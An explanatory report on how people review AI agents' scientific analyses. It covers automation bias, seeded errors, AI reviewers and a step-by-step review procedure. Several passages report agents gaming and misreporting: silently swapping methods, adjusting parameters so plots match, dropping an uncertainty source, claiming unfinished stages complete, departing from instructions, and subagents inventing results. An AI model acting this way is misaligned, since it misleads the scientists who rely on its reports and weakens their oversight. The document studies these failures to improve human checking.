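If the same figures held for reviewers, they would miss 35 faulty analyses (7% of 500) in a set of 1,000 where half had defects. With a much better agent, whose analyses had defects only 1% of the time, they would miss three (30% of ten). The better agent would still be safer, but the low-prevalence effect would reduce the benefit, because faulty analyses would become 50 times rarer and undetected ones only about 12 times rarer. Reading code differs from scanning an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different in code review.

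### Scientists and analysts checking AI work

Hugie and colleagues observed the closest match to a scientist reviewing an agent's analysis. Ten spatial biologists, who study how cells are arranged in tissue, used Anthropic's Claude Science on their own data. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work rather than simply trusting it, and four opened their data or results in napari, a separate image viewer. But eight had trouble following what the agent was doing as it ran. One stopped the agent because it kept working, without explanation, after returning the requested image. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show how many the biologists missed, and the biologists may have checked more carefully because they were being watched.

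Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals a language model's answers to eight questions about a television company's sales. The participants had no professional experience in programming or data science, and they read a plain-language account of the method and results, without the code. Each answer had at least one flaw that the researchers had identified. To discourage over-trust, Virk and Liu put a highlighted note on each task warning that the AI often makes mistakes, had participants restate the method in their own words and list its shortcomings, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

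The participants did not reliably detect any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. For example, nobody objected when the model looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried. Most also overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks did not account for the season, although marketers know that seasons matter. They flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. This fits the common belief that missing steps are harder to notice better than the results of the chatbot study by Gu and colleagues did.

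These misses can't all be attributed to automation bias, because Virk and Liu had no comparison group that reviewed the same analyses presented as a human's work. Some participants lacked the knowledge to judge the method, and one wanted the test data larger than the training data, which is usually a mistake. A scientist would know more statistics and could read the code. The result is more relevant to a senior clinician who signs off on an agent's summary and leaves the code to somebody else.

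*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the steps of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. With the usual display, a long list of steps mixed with summaries, participants missed small errors that mattered to the outcome. A display that focused on the steps gave useful context, but participants could also use it to justify relying too much on the agent. The tasks were everyday questions rather than scientific ones, but a reviewer who reads an agent's log does much the same work.

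### Physicians and teachers given wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a stricter test, a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI judged six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that such training does not stop flawed advice from impairing diagnosis, but it cannot show whether the training reduces the effect.

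Comparing a faulty chatbot with an error-free one measures the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. An experiment with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, instead used the participants' baseline accuracy for comparison. Their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI gave wrong advice.

Like a scientist reviewing an AI's analysis, a physician reading a short case has expert knowledge and a plausible AI answer to assess. But the physician can work out a diagnosis from the same page in minutes, whereas a scientist can't recompute a survival model in their head. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify, so scientists might do worse than physicians on a long analysis. They might also do better, because they can rerun the code and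 usually have days rather than minutes.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people defer to AI more than they would to a colleague, which neither medical comparison shows. More than 1,300 Greek teachers graded a piece of student work in their own subject, which came with a checklist of what was right and wrong and a suggested score of five out of ten. The suggested score was wrong, and the researchers randomly labelled it as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. When the work deserved an eight, the teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct one under the AI label. When it deserved a two, the label made no statistically significant difference.

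The teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. They still deferred to it, even though the checklist made the right grade easy to work out. They seem to have taken the harsh score as a sign of rigour. Reviewers might likewise trust an agent that excludes many patients or reports a cautious null result, although nobody in this experiment was reviewing science.

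### When experts resist, and when they resist too much

Other studies found much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence. Scientists who publish a result under their own names have a stake in it, so they may be less prone to automation bias than the laboratory figures suggest.

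In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. The two groups differ in motivation and background as well as training, so the cause is uncertain. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found a much larger advantage for more advanced training, with an odds ratio of 0.09 for deferring to the AI. If junior residents deferred half the time, that ratio would mean senior residents did so about 8% of the time. The study had only 20 residents, and its researchers want larger studies to confirm the figure. Experience also helped in Dratsch's experiment, but very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave wrong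 advice.

Evidence from daily practice is also more reassuring. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's help with those of physicians who had not. A classifier could not tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show how they would have responded if an assessment had been wrong.

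Reviewers can also reject good work. Lifespan Research Institute's *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a trial in which ChatGPT alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly above the 74% scored by those who could not. Those with access may have disbelieved correct answers or asked less useful questions. Hugie and colleagues cite a field study of three radiology departments where radiologists in two did not use the AI's input in their final decisions. The department that did use it had put substantial effort into investigating the AI's recommendations.

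*Trusting the Tool* notes that people often stop using automation because of false alarms. If a data contract stops the sleep analysis every week over harmless rounding, the statistician will learn to dismiss its warnings, including the one about zeros.

### Making reviewers think before they see the answer

The clinic's specialist could write down what to expect before opening the agent's draft, for example that the drug should add 15 to 45 minutes of sleep and that about five patients in each group will have no recording. The agent's finding of slightly less sleep with the drug would then need an explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments outside science in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. According to Hugie and colleagues, participants in that research gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so a laboratory's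 reviewers may quietly drop the step.

The pathology experts also decided first, and they still abandoned 38 correct judgements. There was no comparison group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it is impossible to know whether the experts would have abandoned more if they had not decided first. In research, a reviewer who writes down an expected result may also send back a correct result that is surprising and pass a faulty one that matches. Written expectations are more useful for choosing which results to check against the raw data than for deciding which to accept.

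Hiding the agent's conclusion until someone has checked the code should help for the same reason, though none of the experiments above tested this. It might have helped the analyst in Gu and colleagues' study who based their expected answer on the AI's explanation. A laboratory that tries this should also remove the agent's comments from the code, since a comment such as "zeros are sleepless nights" can anchor the reviewer just as a conclusion can.

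A reviewer who must report a specific finding can't just write "approved". Virk and Liu's participants had to list shortcomings and still missed serious flaws, but every group had this requirement, so its effect is unknown. Reviewers who are required to find flaws may also report ones that don't exist. Asking for a checkable fact, such as how many patients have a recording of zero, seems safer because the reviewer must open the data to find it.

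Virk and Liu measured the effect of layout in a second survey with 18 professionals. In one task, the AI had tested a single price instead of the requested range. Five of ten participants noticed this in the original version, eight of nine when the explanation was divided into clear steps, and four of nine when each step also listed two alternative methods. However, on half of the eight tasks, participants who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. These differences are only suggestive because the groups were so small.

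*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A laboratory that judged the display by its reviewers' confidence would overestimate its benefit.

The best-measured countermeasure comes from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the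 traffic light, which gives physicians new information about each case as well as a reason to be careful. The light may also wrongly show green if the three models share ChatGPT's error.

Warnings alone often do not work. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that telling people about the low-prevalence effect has not eliminated it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted the views of people writing essays on contentious issues, whether or not the researchers had warned them.

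### Seeding errors and rotating reviewers

Seeding an analysis with errors counters complacency by making errors less rare, and it also measures how well the reviewer catches them. At the sleep clinic, a colleague could copy a finished analysis and change "15 or more" to "more than 15", or delete the age adjustment. The colleague would record each change in a sealed file, as the LIGO team did with its envelope, and open it after the review. The clinic would then have to discard the altered copy so that no one uses it as the real analysis.

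Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 seeded errors over a year, a detection rate of 60%, and also finds six real defects. If real defects are as easy to find as seeded errors, there were about ten, and the reviewer missed about four. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which puts the number of missed defects between one and eleven. The estimate will also be too low if the colleague plants obvious slips while the real defects are subtle, such as an unsuitable exclusion that follows the plan.

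The evidence that seeding makes people more vigilant comes from visual search. Adding trials with known targets, and telling participants after each one whether they had been right, reduced the low-prevalence effect. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A reviewer who repeatedly sees planted inequality errors may therefore get better at finding those but not at noticing a missing covariate. The clinic should vary the seeds, base them on defects it has found, and tell the reviewer afterwards what they missed.

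Rotating reviewers would bring in someone who has not watched the agent succeed twenty times. None of these studies tested rotation, so the argument for it comes from the experiments about trust. A newcomer may not know what a zero from this wristband means, so the clinic could keep the sleep specialist on every trial and rotate only the programmer, who can find most of what they need in the plan and the code.

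## AI reviewers as a first pass before the expert

Reviewers spend much of their time searching for errors, and a second AI system can do some of that searching before anyone opens the files. At the sleep clinic, it could read the plan, script, tables and draft, list possible errors, test each one by running code, and give the statistician a short list with the most serious problem first. The entry for the zeros might include the line of the script that computes the averages, the twelve rows involved, and how much the drug's estimated effect changes when those rows are treated as missing. The statistician could confirm the problem in a few minutes. Whether the list saves time overall depends on how many of its other entries are false alarms.

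### How OSVERIFY separates searching from testing

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, present OSVERIFY, a system for cases where AI produces more candidate solutions than experts can read. They tested it on mathematical proofs. Their starting point is that finding an error somewhere in a long argument is harder than deciding whether one specific alleged error is real. The system works as follows:

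1. A language model, acting as the error proposer, reads the whole solution and lists possible errors, with the reason why each might invalidate it.
2. The model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each of those in two, unless a part is too simple to divide. It searches every part separately, with the full problem and solution still in view. A complete split gives seven searches: the whole, two halves and four quarters.
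3. The system merges identical proposals.
4. An error validator receives one proposed error at a time and classes it as not real, real but minor, or substantial. It repeats each judgement 16 times.
5. The share of "substantial" verdicts becomes the error's score. The solution's score is the highest among its errors, because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.
6. If the solution's score reaches a threshold, the system rejects it. Otherwise the solution goes to a human expert.

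The threshold follows from what Nie and colleagues call a one-sided objective. The system should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. They limit wrongful rejections because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, and discarding one may lose a discovery. Overall accuracy would be a poor objective because, if only one candidate in 100 is valid, a system that rejects everything is 99% accurate.

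The next table shows the share of invalid solutions rejected with wrongful rejections limited to 5%. In the voting method, the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged each whole solution 16 times.

| Test set | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (AI solutions that experts had marked step by step) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
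| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have to read 46% fewer invalid solutions than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, R the share of invalid ones rejected and F the share of valid ones wrongly rejected, the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one that gets through is

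1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

If one candidate in ten is valid and F is 5%, the research-problem results imply that the expert would read about 7.1 solutions for each valid one with voting and 5.0 with OSVERIFY. If 95% of candidates were valid, those figures would fall to about 1.04 and 1.02, so the better filter would save the expert almost no reading. A laboratory whose agent is usually right would therefore open the analyses the system flags instead of discarding them.

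The 5% limit may not hold on new problems, because Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the same problems they used for the test. They also used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With stronger models, OSVERIFY found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after correction. Data analysis may be harder to check this way, because a validator can test a proof from its text alone, but recognizing that a zero in wristband data is a missing value requires some knowledge of wristbands.

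### Detection rates on planted errors

The highest detection rates come from a 2026 rerun of the BMJ trial in which human reviewers had found about three of nine major errors. For the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the trial's three papers to 15 language models. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, and even the weakest model found more than half. Because the old papers might have been in the models' training data, the team also tested the models on 58 trials from 2026, most of them published after training had ended. The best detection rate on these newer trials was 99%.

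Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a person may stop looking after finding one fatal flaw, while a language model doesn't. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. The key leaves less room for favouritism, but an AI judge might still accept a vague comment as a match.

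The models reported flaws in 14 to 29% of unaltered papers. Some of these flaws may have been real, since the one they reported most often was that the conclusions went further than the results, which is true of some published papers.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used subtler errors and reported lower detection rates. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, after a first set proved too easy. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times revealed no further errors, so a laboratory that wants a second AI review would do better to use a different model.

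Pooling reviews also combines their false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard together made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check whether comments about anything other than the planted errors were correct, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate.

### Errors nobody planted

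These detection rates may overstate how often AI reviewers catch errors that weren't planted. Someone has to think of an error to plant it, but the errors left in a finished analysis are often ones that nobody thought of. A planted error may also contradict the rest of the paper. If someone changes "15 or more" to "more than 15" in the methods section, the patient counts in the tables no longer fit. To avoid easy cases, *SciReview*, another benchmark, uses expert-written conceptual errors that are plausible in their immediate context and excludes trivial ones.

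The share of errors an AI reviewer catches also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong numbers and 10% of missing steps. On a test with nine wrong numbers for every missing step, it catches 82% of the errors. If the two kinds are equally common in real analyses, it catches only 50% there. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and acknowledges that nobody knows the mix in real analyses.

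Researchers have also run AI reviewers on papers with no planted errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average number of objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, rose from 3.8 per paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference to 5.9 in 2025. Such counts can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

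Experts can, however, judge whether each criticism is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of 82 *Nature*-family papers. The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files and any submitted code, and each raised up to five criticisms per paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
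|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Between 14 and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear, but the correct ones were more often important than the best human reviewer's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of these were correct. The AI reviewers' errors came mostly from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long files, and exaggerating minor issues. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time and on its significance only 60% of the time.

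*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to reviewing an AI-performed analysis, because the AI reviewers could open the data and run the code. The test used 72 projects by graduate students who had modelled data over time, including the spread of diseases. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their points. Lee and colleagues compared these reviews with those of four AI agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions.

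On average, each agent raised only 32 to 36% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised. But the agents also found silent errors that people had overlooked. One disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections, and another analysis ran a key calculation on simulated rather than real data. The agent with no special instructions reported six or seven major problems per project that no human had raised. Lee and colleagues verified only selected cases, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

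All four agents missed 271 of the issues that human reviewers raised. More than half of these concerned the argument or the interpretation of the statistics. For example, human reviewers recognised when an analysis had too little information to determine a quantity, rather than blaming the search for failing to find the best value. The agents were better at finding faults in the code than at judging what the results meant.

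One of the agents had to challenge its own findings before reporting them, much as OSVERIFY's validator does, but it still raised only 32.5% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Challenging findings can remove false alarms, but it can't find errors that the first search missed.

### Missing steps

All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's benchmark were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. None of the systems' reviews raised the possibility that something was missing. Every sentence that remains after a deletion may be correct, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there to notice the omission.

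Litvak cites another benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models against CONSORT, a checklist of what a clinical trial report should contain. The models could recognise well-reported items but could not reliably detect missing ones.

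More specific instructions seem to help. Lee and colleagues gave one agent a 13-item checklist and the course's list of common errors. It reported the lack of a comparison with a simpler model as a major problem in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without the checklist did so in none. But the agents with checklists focused less on errors in the code, so it may be worth running one reviewer with a checklist and one without.

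The sleep clinic could turn its plan into a checklist and have the AI reviewer find the line of code that carries out each item. If no line adjusts for age, the reviewer reports that item as missing. This check would not reveal anything the plan itself leaves out.

### Counting true and false flags

When defects are rare, most flags are false even if the AI reviewer is good. Suppose a laboratory's agent produces 1,000 analyses, of which 20 have a serious defect. The AI reviewer flags 90% of the defective analyses and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. That gives 18 true flags and 196 false ones, so about one flag in 12 is true. If an expert needs half an hour to check each flag, they will spend 107 hours checking them all, including 98 hours on false flags.

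| Defective analyses per 1,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Defects missed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 20% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 107 |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 500 | 90% | 20% | 450 | 100 | 50 | 275 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% saves about 75 hours but, in this example, also misses two more defects. When half the analyses are defective, more than four in five of the original AI reviewer's flags are correct. A benchmark with errors planted in every paper is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be false when most analyses are sound.

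The half-hour figure is an assumption. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about seven minutes per rating, including time spent reading the papers, but they did not have to rerun an analysis. The number of comments also matters, because an AI reviewer that must return five criticisms will return five even for a sound analysis. It should be allowed to return none, as OSVERIFY's error proposer is.

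### Replacing human reading or advising it

Gary King and Steven Worthington, who run a paid peer-review service at Harvard, compared 134 human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus and concluded that the AI reviews were better, though they had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers (Times Higher Education, *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*). GPT-5.5 picked the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors, who looked at ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews and instead have an editor read the paper, an AI review and the author's reply.

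Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, argues that King and Worthington's paper claims more than it proves. The judges rated the quality of whole reviews, and a persuasive review can still contain wrong criticisms. Musgrave also describes the worry that writing standards into a journal's prompts would lock in the views that are dominant now. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform. Kim and colleagues' results support that concern, since pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points.

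Replacing people with an AI reviewer is easiest to justify for routine checks. It can cheaply compare the clinic's code with the plan, check units, and match the numbers in the draft to the tables, and a person can usually confirm a flag quickly. The evidence doesn't support letting it decide whether the exclusions suit the drug or whether the conclusion follows from the results, because Lee and colleagues' agents missed many issues of this kind. An expert should still read the plan, the excluded rows and the claims, even if the AI reviewer flags nothing.

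Advice from an AI reviewer can still do harm if it makes people look less carefully for errors, as may have happened to the AI-assisted teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study. Google's more recent Paper Assistant Tool has helped some authors. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to a 2026 machine-learning conference, 35% said the tool had found errors in their manuscripts, Qazinform reports.

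None of these studies measured how many more defects experts find in an AI-performed analysis when they have a short, tested list from an AI reviewer. A laboratory could measure this by planting known errors in analyses, giving the list to a random half of its experts, and comparing the two groups on errors found, false alarms and hours spent.

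## Combining the checks into a review procedure

An AI reviewer's list of possible errors helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it. A laboratory that uses several checks must therefore decide the order in which to apply them, who judges the outcome of each, and when to send the work back.

### The procedure in order

The sleep clinic could take its next analysis through seven steps.

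| Step | Who decides | What sends the work back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the analysis plan | Sleep specialist and statistician | An exclusion or comparison that doesn't suit the question, or a rule that two people could read differently |
| 2. Fix the tests and controls | Statistician, with a colleague who keeps the hidden cases | An expected value that came from the agent, or a critical step with no test |
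| 3. Run the analysis | Checking programs, which stop the run; the statistician approves any change to a rule | A failed test or control, or a broken data contract |
| 4. Inspect the intermediate data | Sleep specialist | Values or removed rows that make no sense for these patients |
| 5. Compare the code with the plan | A programmer who did not supervise the run | A planned step with no matching code, or code that does something the plan doesn't mention |
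| 6. Check the claims | Sleep specialist and statistician | A sentence that goes further than the output |
| 7. Sign off | The investigator who answers for the trial | An open objection, a missing record, or files that differ from the ones the reviewers checked |

The plan comes first because the later steps rely on it. The plan includes the rule that drops patients without a recording, so a programmer who compares the code with the plan in step 5 will find that they match. The tests come before the run so that the agent's code can't influence the expected values. An AI reviewer can prepare lists for steps 5 and 6, and a second programmer can rebuild the critical variables in step 5.

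In step 4, the specialist should see the data before the result. If the files call the groups A and B, the specialist can notice that ten patients in one group and two in the other have no recording, without knowing which group took the drug. Stopping at this point can feel like lost time. In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du describes a literature search that returned 9,643 records, or 5,032 after his team merged exact duplicates. The spreadsheet looked substantial, but the team did not start screening because it still had to search one more database, finish removing duplicates and have the search strategy independently reviewed.

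For step 6, Du writes three statements about each major finding: what the evidence shows, the strongest claim it supports, and a claim it does not support. In the clinic example, the unsupported claim might be that the drug helps "adults with insomnia", since every patient was over 65. Du also gives an example of missing records that should block a sign-off. He found an old conference abstract in his team's files with precise study counts and pooled effects, but no extraction sheet, analysis code or references to show where they came from. The figures could have been right, but the team marked them as unverified and rebuilt the review.

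When a check finds a fault, the clinic goes back to the earliest step the fault affects and repeats every later step. If the programmer finds in step 5 that the script doesn't adjust for age, the agent corrects the script and the clinic reruns the analysis from step 3. If the specialist objects in step 4 to dropping the patients without recordings, the fault is in the plan, so the clinic goes back to step 1. If anyone has already seen the result, the clinic should report it under both versions of the plan.

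### How many defects get past three checks

Suppose agents produce 1,000 draft analyses, of which 200 (20%) are defective. Three checks detect 50%, 40% and 50% of the defective drafts, and their misses are independent. The first check finds 100, the second finds 40 of the remaining 100, and the third finds 30 of the remaining 60. Thirty defective drafts are left, so 3% of all drafts escape:

0.20 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.03.

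Now suppose that half of the defects are invisible to all three checks. This could happen if three people each compared the code with the plan, because none of them would detect an unsuitable exclusion in the plan itself. The checks have the same average detection rates as before, so the first still finds 50% of all defective drafts and must therefore catch all 100 visible defects. The other two checks find nothing more, and the 100 invisible defects remain, affecting 10% of all drafts.

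More generally, if D is the share of drafts that are defective, u the share of defects that no check can see, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the average detection rates, the share that escapes is

D × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − d₁/(1 − u)) × (1 − d₂/(1 − u)) × (1 − d₃/(1 − u))].

With a fifth of the defects invisible, about 5% of drafts escape.

The variety of checks therefore matters as well as their number. A fourth check that finds half of the visible defects would cut the escapes from 3% to 1.5% in the first case but would not reduce them in the second. A sleep specialist who reads the plan and finds 40% of the invisible defects would lower the 10% to 6%. A laboratory can look for such gaps by seeding several kinds of errors and recording which checks find each one. If all the checks miss the same kind, the laboratory needs a different type of check.

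Additional checks also send back more sound drafts. If each of the three checks wrongly sends back 10% of the 800 sound drafts, independently of the others, about 217 go back at least once. That is more than the 170 defective drafts that the checks catch in the first case.

### Approval at every step or one review at the end

Two groups of particle physicists chose nearly opposite ways to supervise agents. In *Agentic AI* (Badea, Maggi and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote and ran all the code for a measurement from archived collisions, but a physicist had to approve each step with a large effect on the result. These steps included selecting collisions, correcting for detector distortions, combining the uncertainties, and interpreting the result. The physicists also inspected the output between approvals. While checking the selected collisions, they noticed too many pointing in one direction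 around the beam and traced the excess to one region of the detector before letting the analysis continue. If they had noticed it only in the final result, they would have had to examine every correction in between.

Moreno and colleagues call their design fundamentally different from this one. Their AI reviewers must approve the written output of each phase before the next begins, and a physicist makes only one decision during the analysis, before the agent sees the full data. The researchers still want experts to check the final output thoroughly before anyone treats it as a scientific result. Neither group tried the other's design on the same analysis, so their papers don't show which design lets fewer defects through.

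Even a review done only at the end can find a great deal if the reviewer rebuilds the analysis. In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall released a paper in which Claude Code extended his earlier study of American counties that mail a ballot to every voter. Hall explains in the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science?* that he first asked Claude for a plan, and the work then took less than an hour. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, audited the paper by collecting the data and running the analysis himself. Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly. Its main new estimate, the effect of mail ballots on the Democratic vote share, was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the audit.

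The close agreement hid several departures from the instructions. The agent had left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in two states, changed the definition of turnout, and skipped a requested comparison of the years before and after 2018. In one robustness check, it excluded the 2024 election, although the prompt had suggested excluding 2020. Its paper also described one analysis as limited to Californian counties that eventually adopted a particular voting law, but the code included others.

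Straus also found that the agent dated postal voting in California from each county's adoption of the voting law, even though the whole state began posting ballots to every voter in 2020. When Straus counted all the state's counties as having postal voting from that year, the estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Somebody who knew about the statewide change could have settled the definition before the run, as in step 1. Independent rebuilding did not prevent every error, because an unclear official website initially led Straus to give one county the same wrong adoption date as the agent.

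Having a person approve every step keeps an early error from spreading, but approving many sound steps in a row encourages complacency. Someone who has approved each choice may also find it hard to question the analysis as a whole. The clinic's procedure is a compromise. A person makes the decisions that later work depends on, and step 5 brings in a programmer who has not approved any earlier step. None of these studies tested that combination.

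### What supervising scientists found

During a 2026 internship at a drug company, a statistician writing for Boston University built a pipeline with AI to find and screen published papers and extract their summary statistics. The results looked good at first, but about an hour later the statistician checked the output closely and found wrong statistics, missing results and mismatched paper identifiers. The model's own quality control had missed all of these errors. The statistician then read the code and found that the model had replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, and did not report the change.

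Nobody on the team could properly review the software engineering. The statistician's colleagues were computational biologists with little background in Python development, so they spot-checked the output and did not read that code. Spot checks often miss rare errors. If 2% of the extracted numbers were wrong, a random check of 20 numbers would miss all of the errors about two-thirds of the time.

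Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match, gives a fuller account in his guest essay for Anthropic. In December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the shape of the spray of particles from electron–positron collisions. He had Claude, GPT and Gemini draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and gave Claude instructions only as text. He caught errors at several stages:

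- During the run, Claude announced that it had finished the first stage after seven of its 14 tasks. Schwartz noticed the other seven were missing.
- After Claude had revised the first draft and could find no more errors, Schwartz examined a plot with an uncertainty band. He had asked for three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve.
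- When he reviewed the next full draft, he found that the central formula was wrong. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on it.
- He then told Claude which standard cross-checks to run. Each took about five minutes and exposed further bugs.

The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. An approval step after the derivation might have caught the error before the later calculations, but only if the approver had worked through the formula. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. Agreement among the three was a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed terms. He had deliberately chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and a supervisor without that knowledge would probably have caught less.

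In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and had experts review the finished work. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The papers' original authors graded the agents' manuscripts on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The manuscripts received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

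The agents did the engineering without help and caught some errors themselves. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the lead agent, which was told to double-check, caught it before the final draft. The human experts considered the faults in reasoning and design the most serious. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that manuscript, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different versions of the same test.

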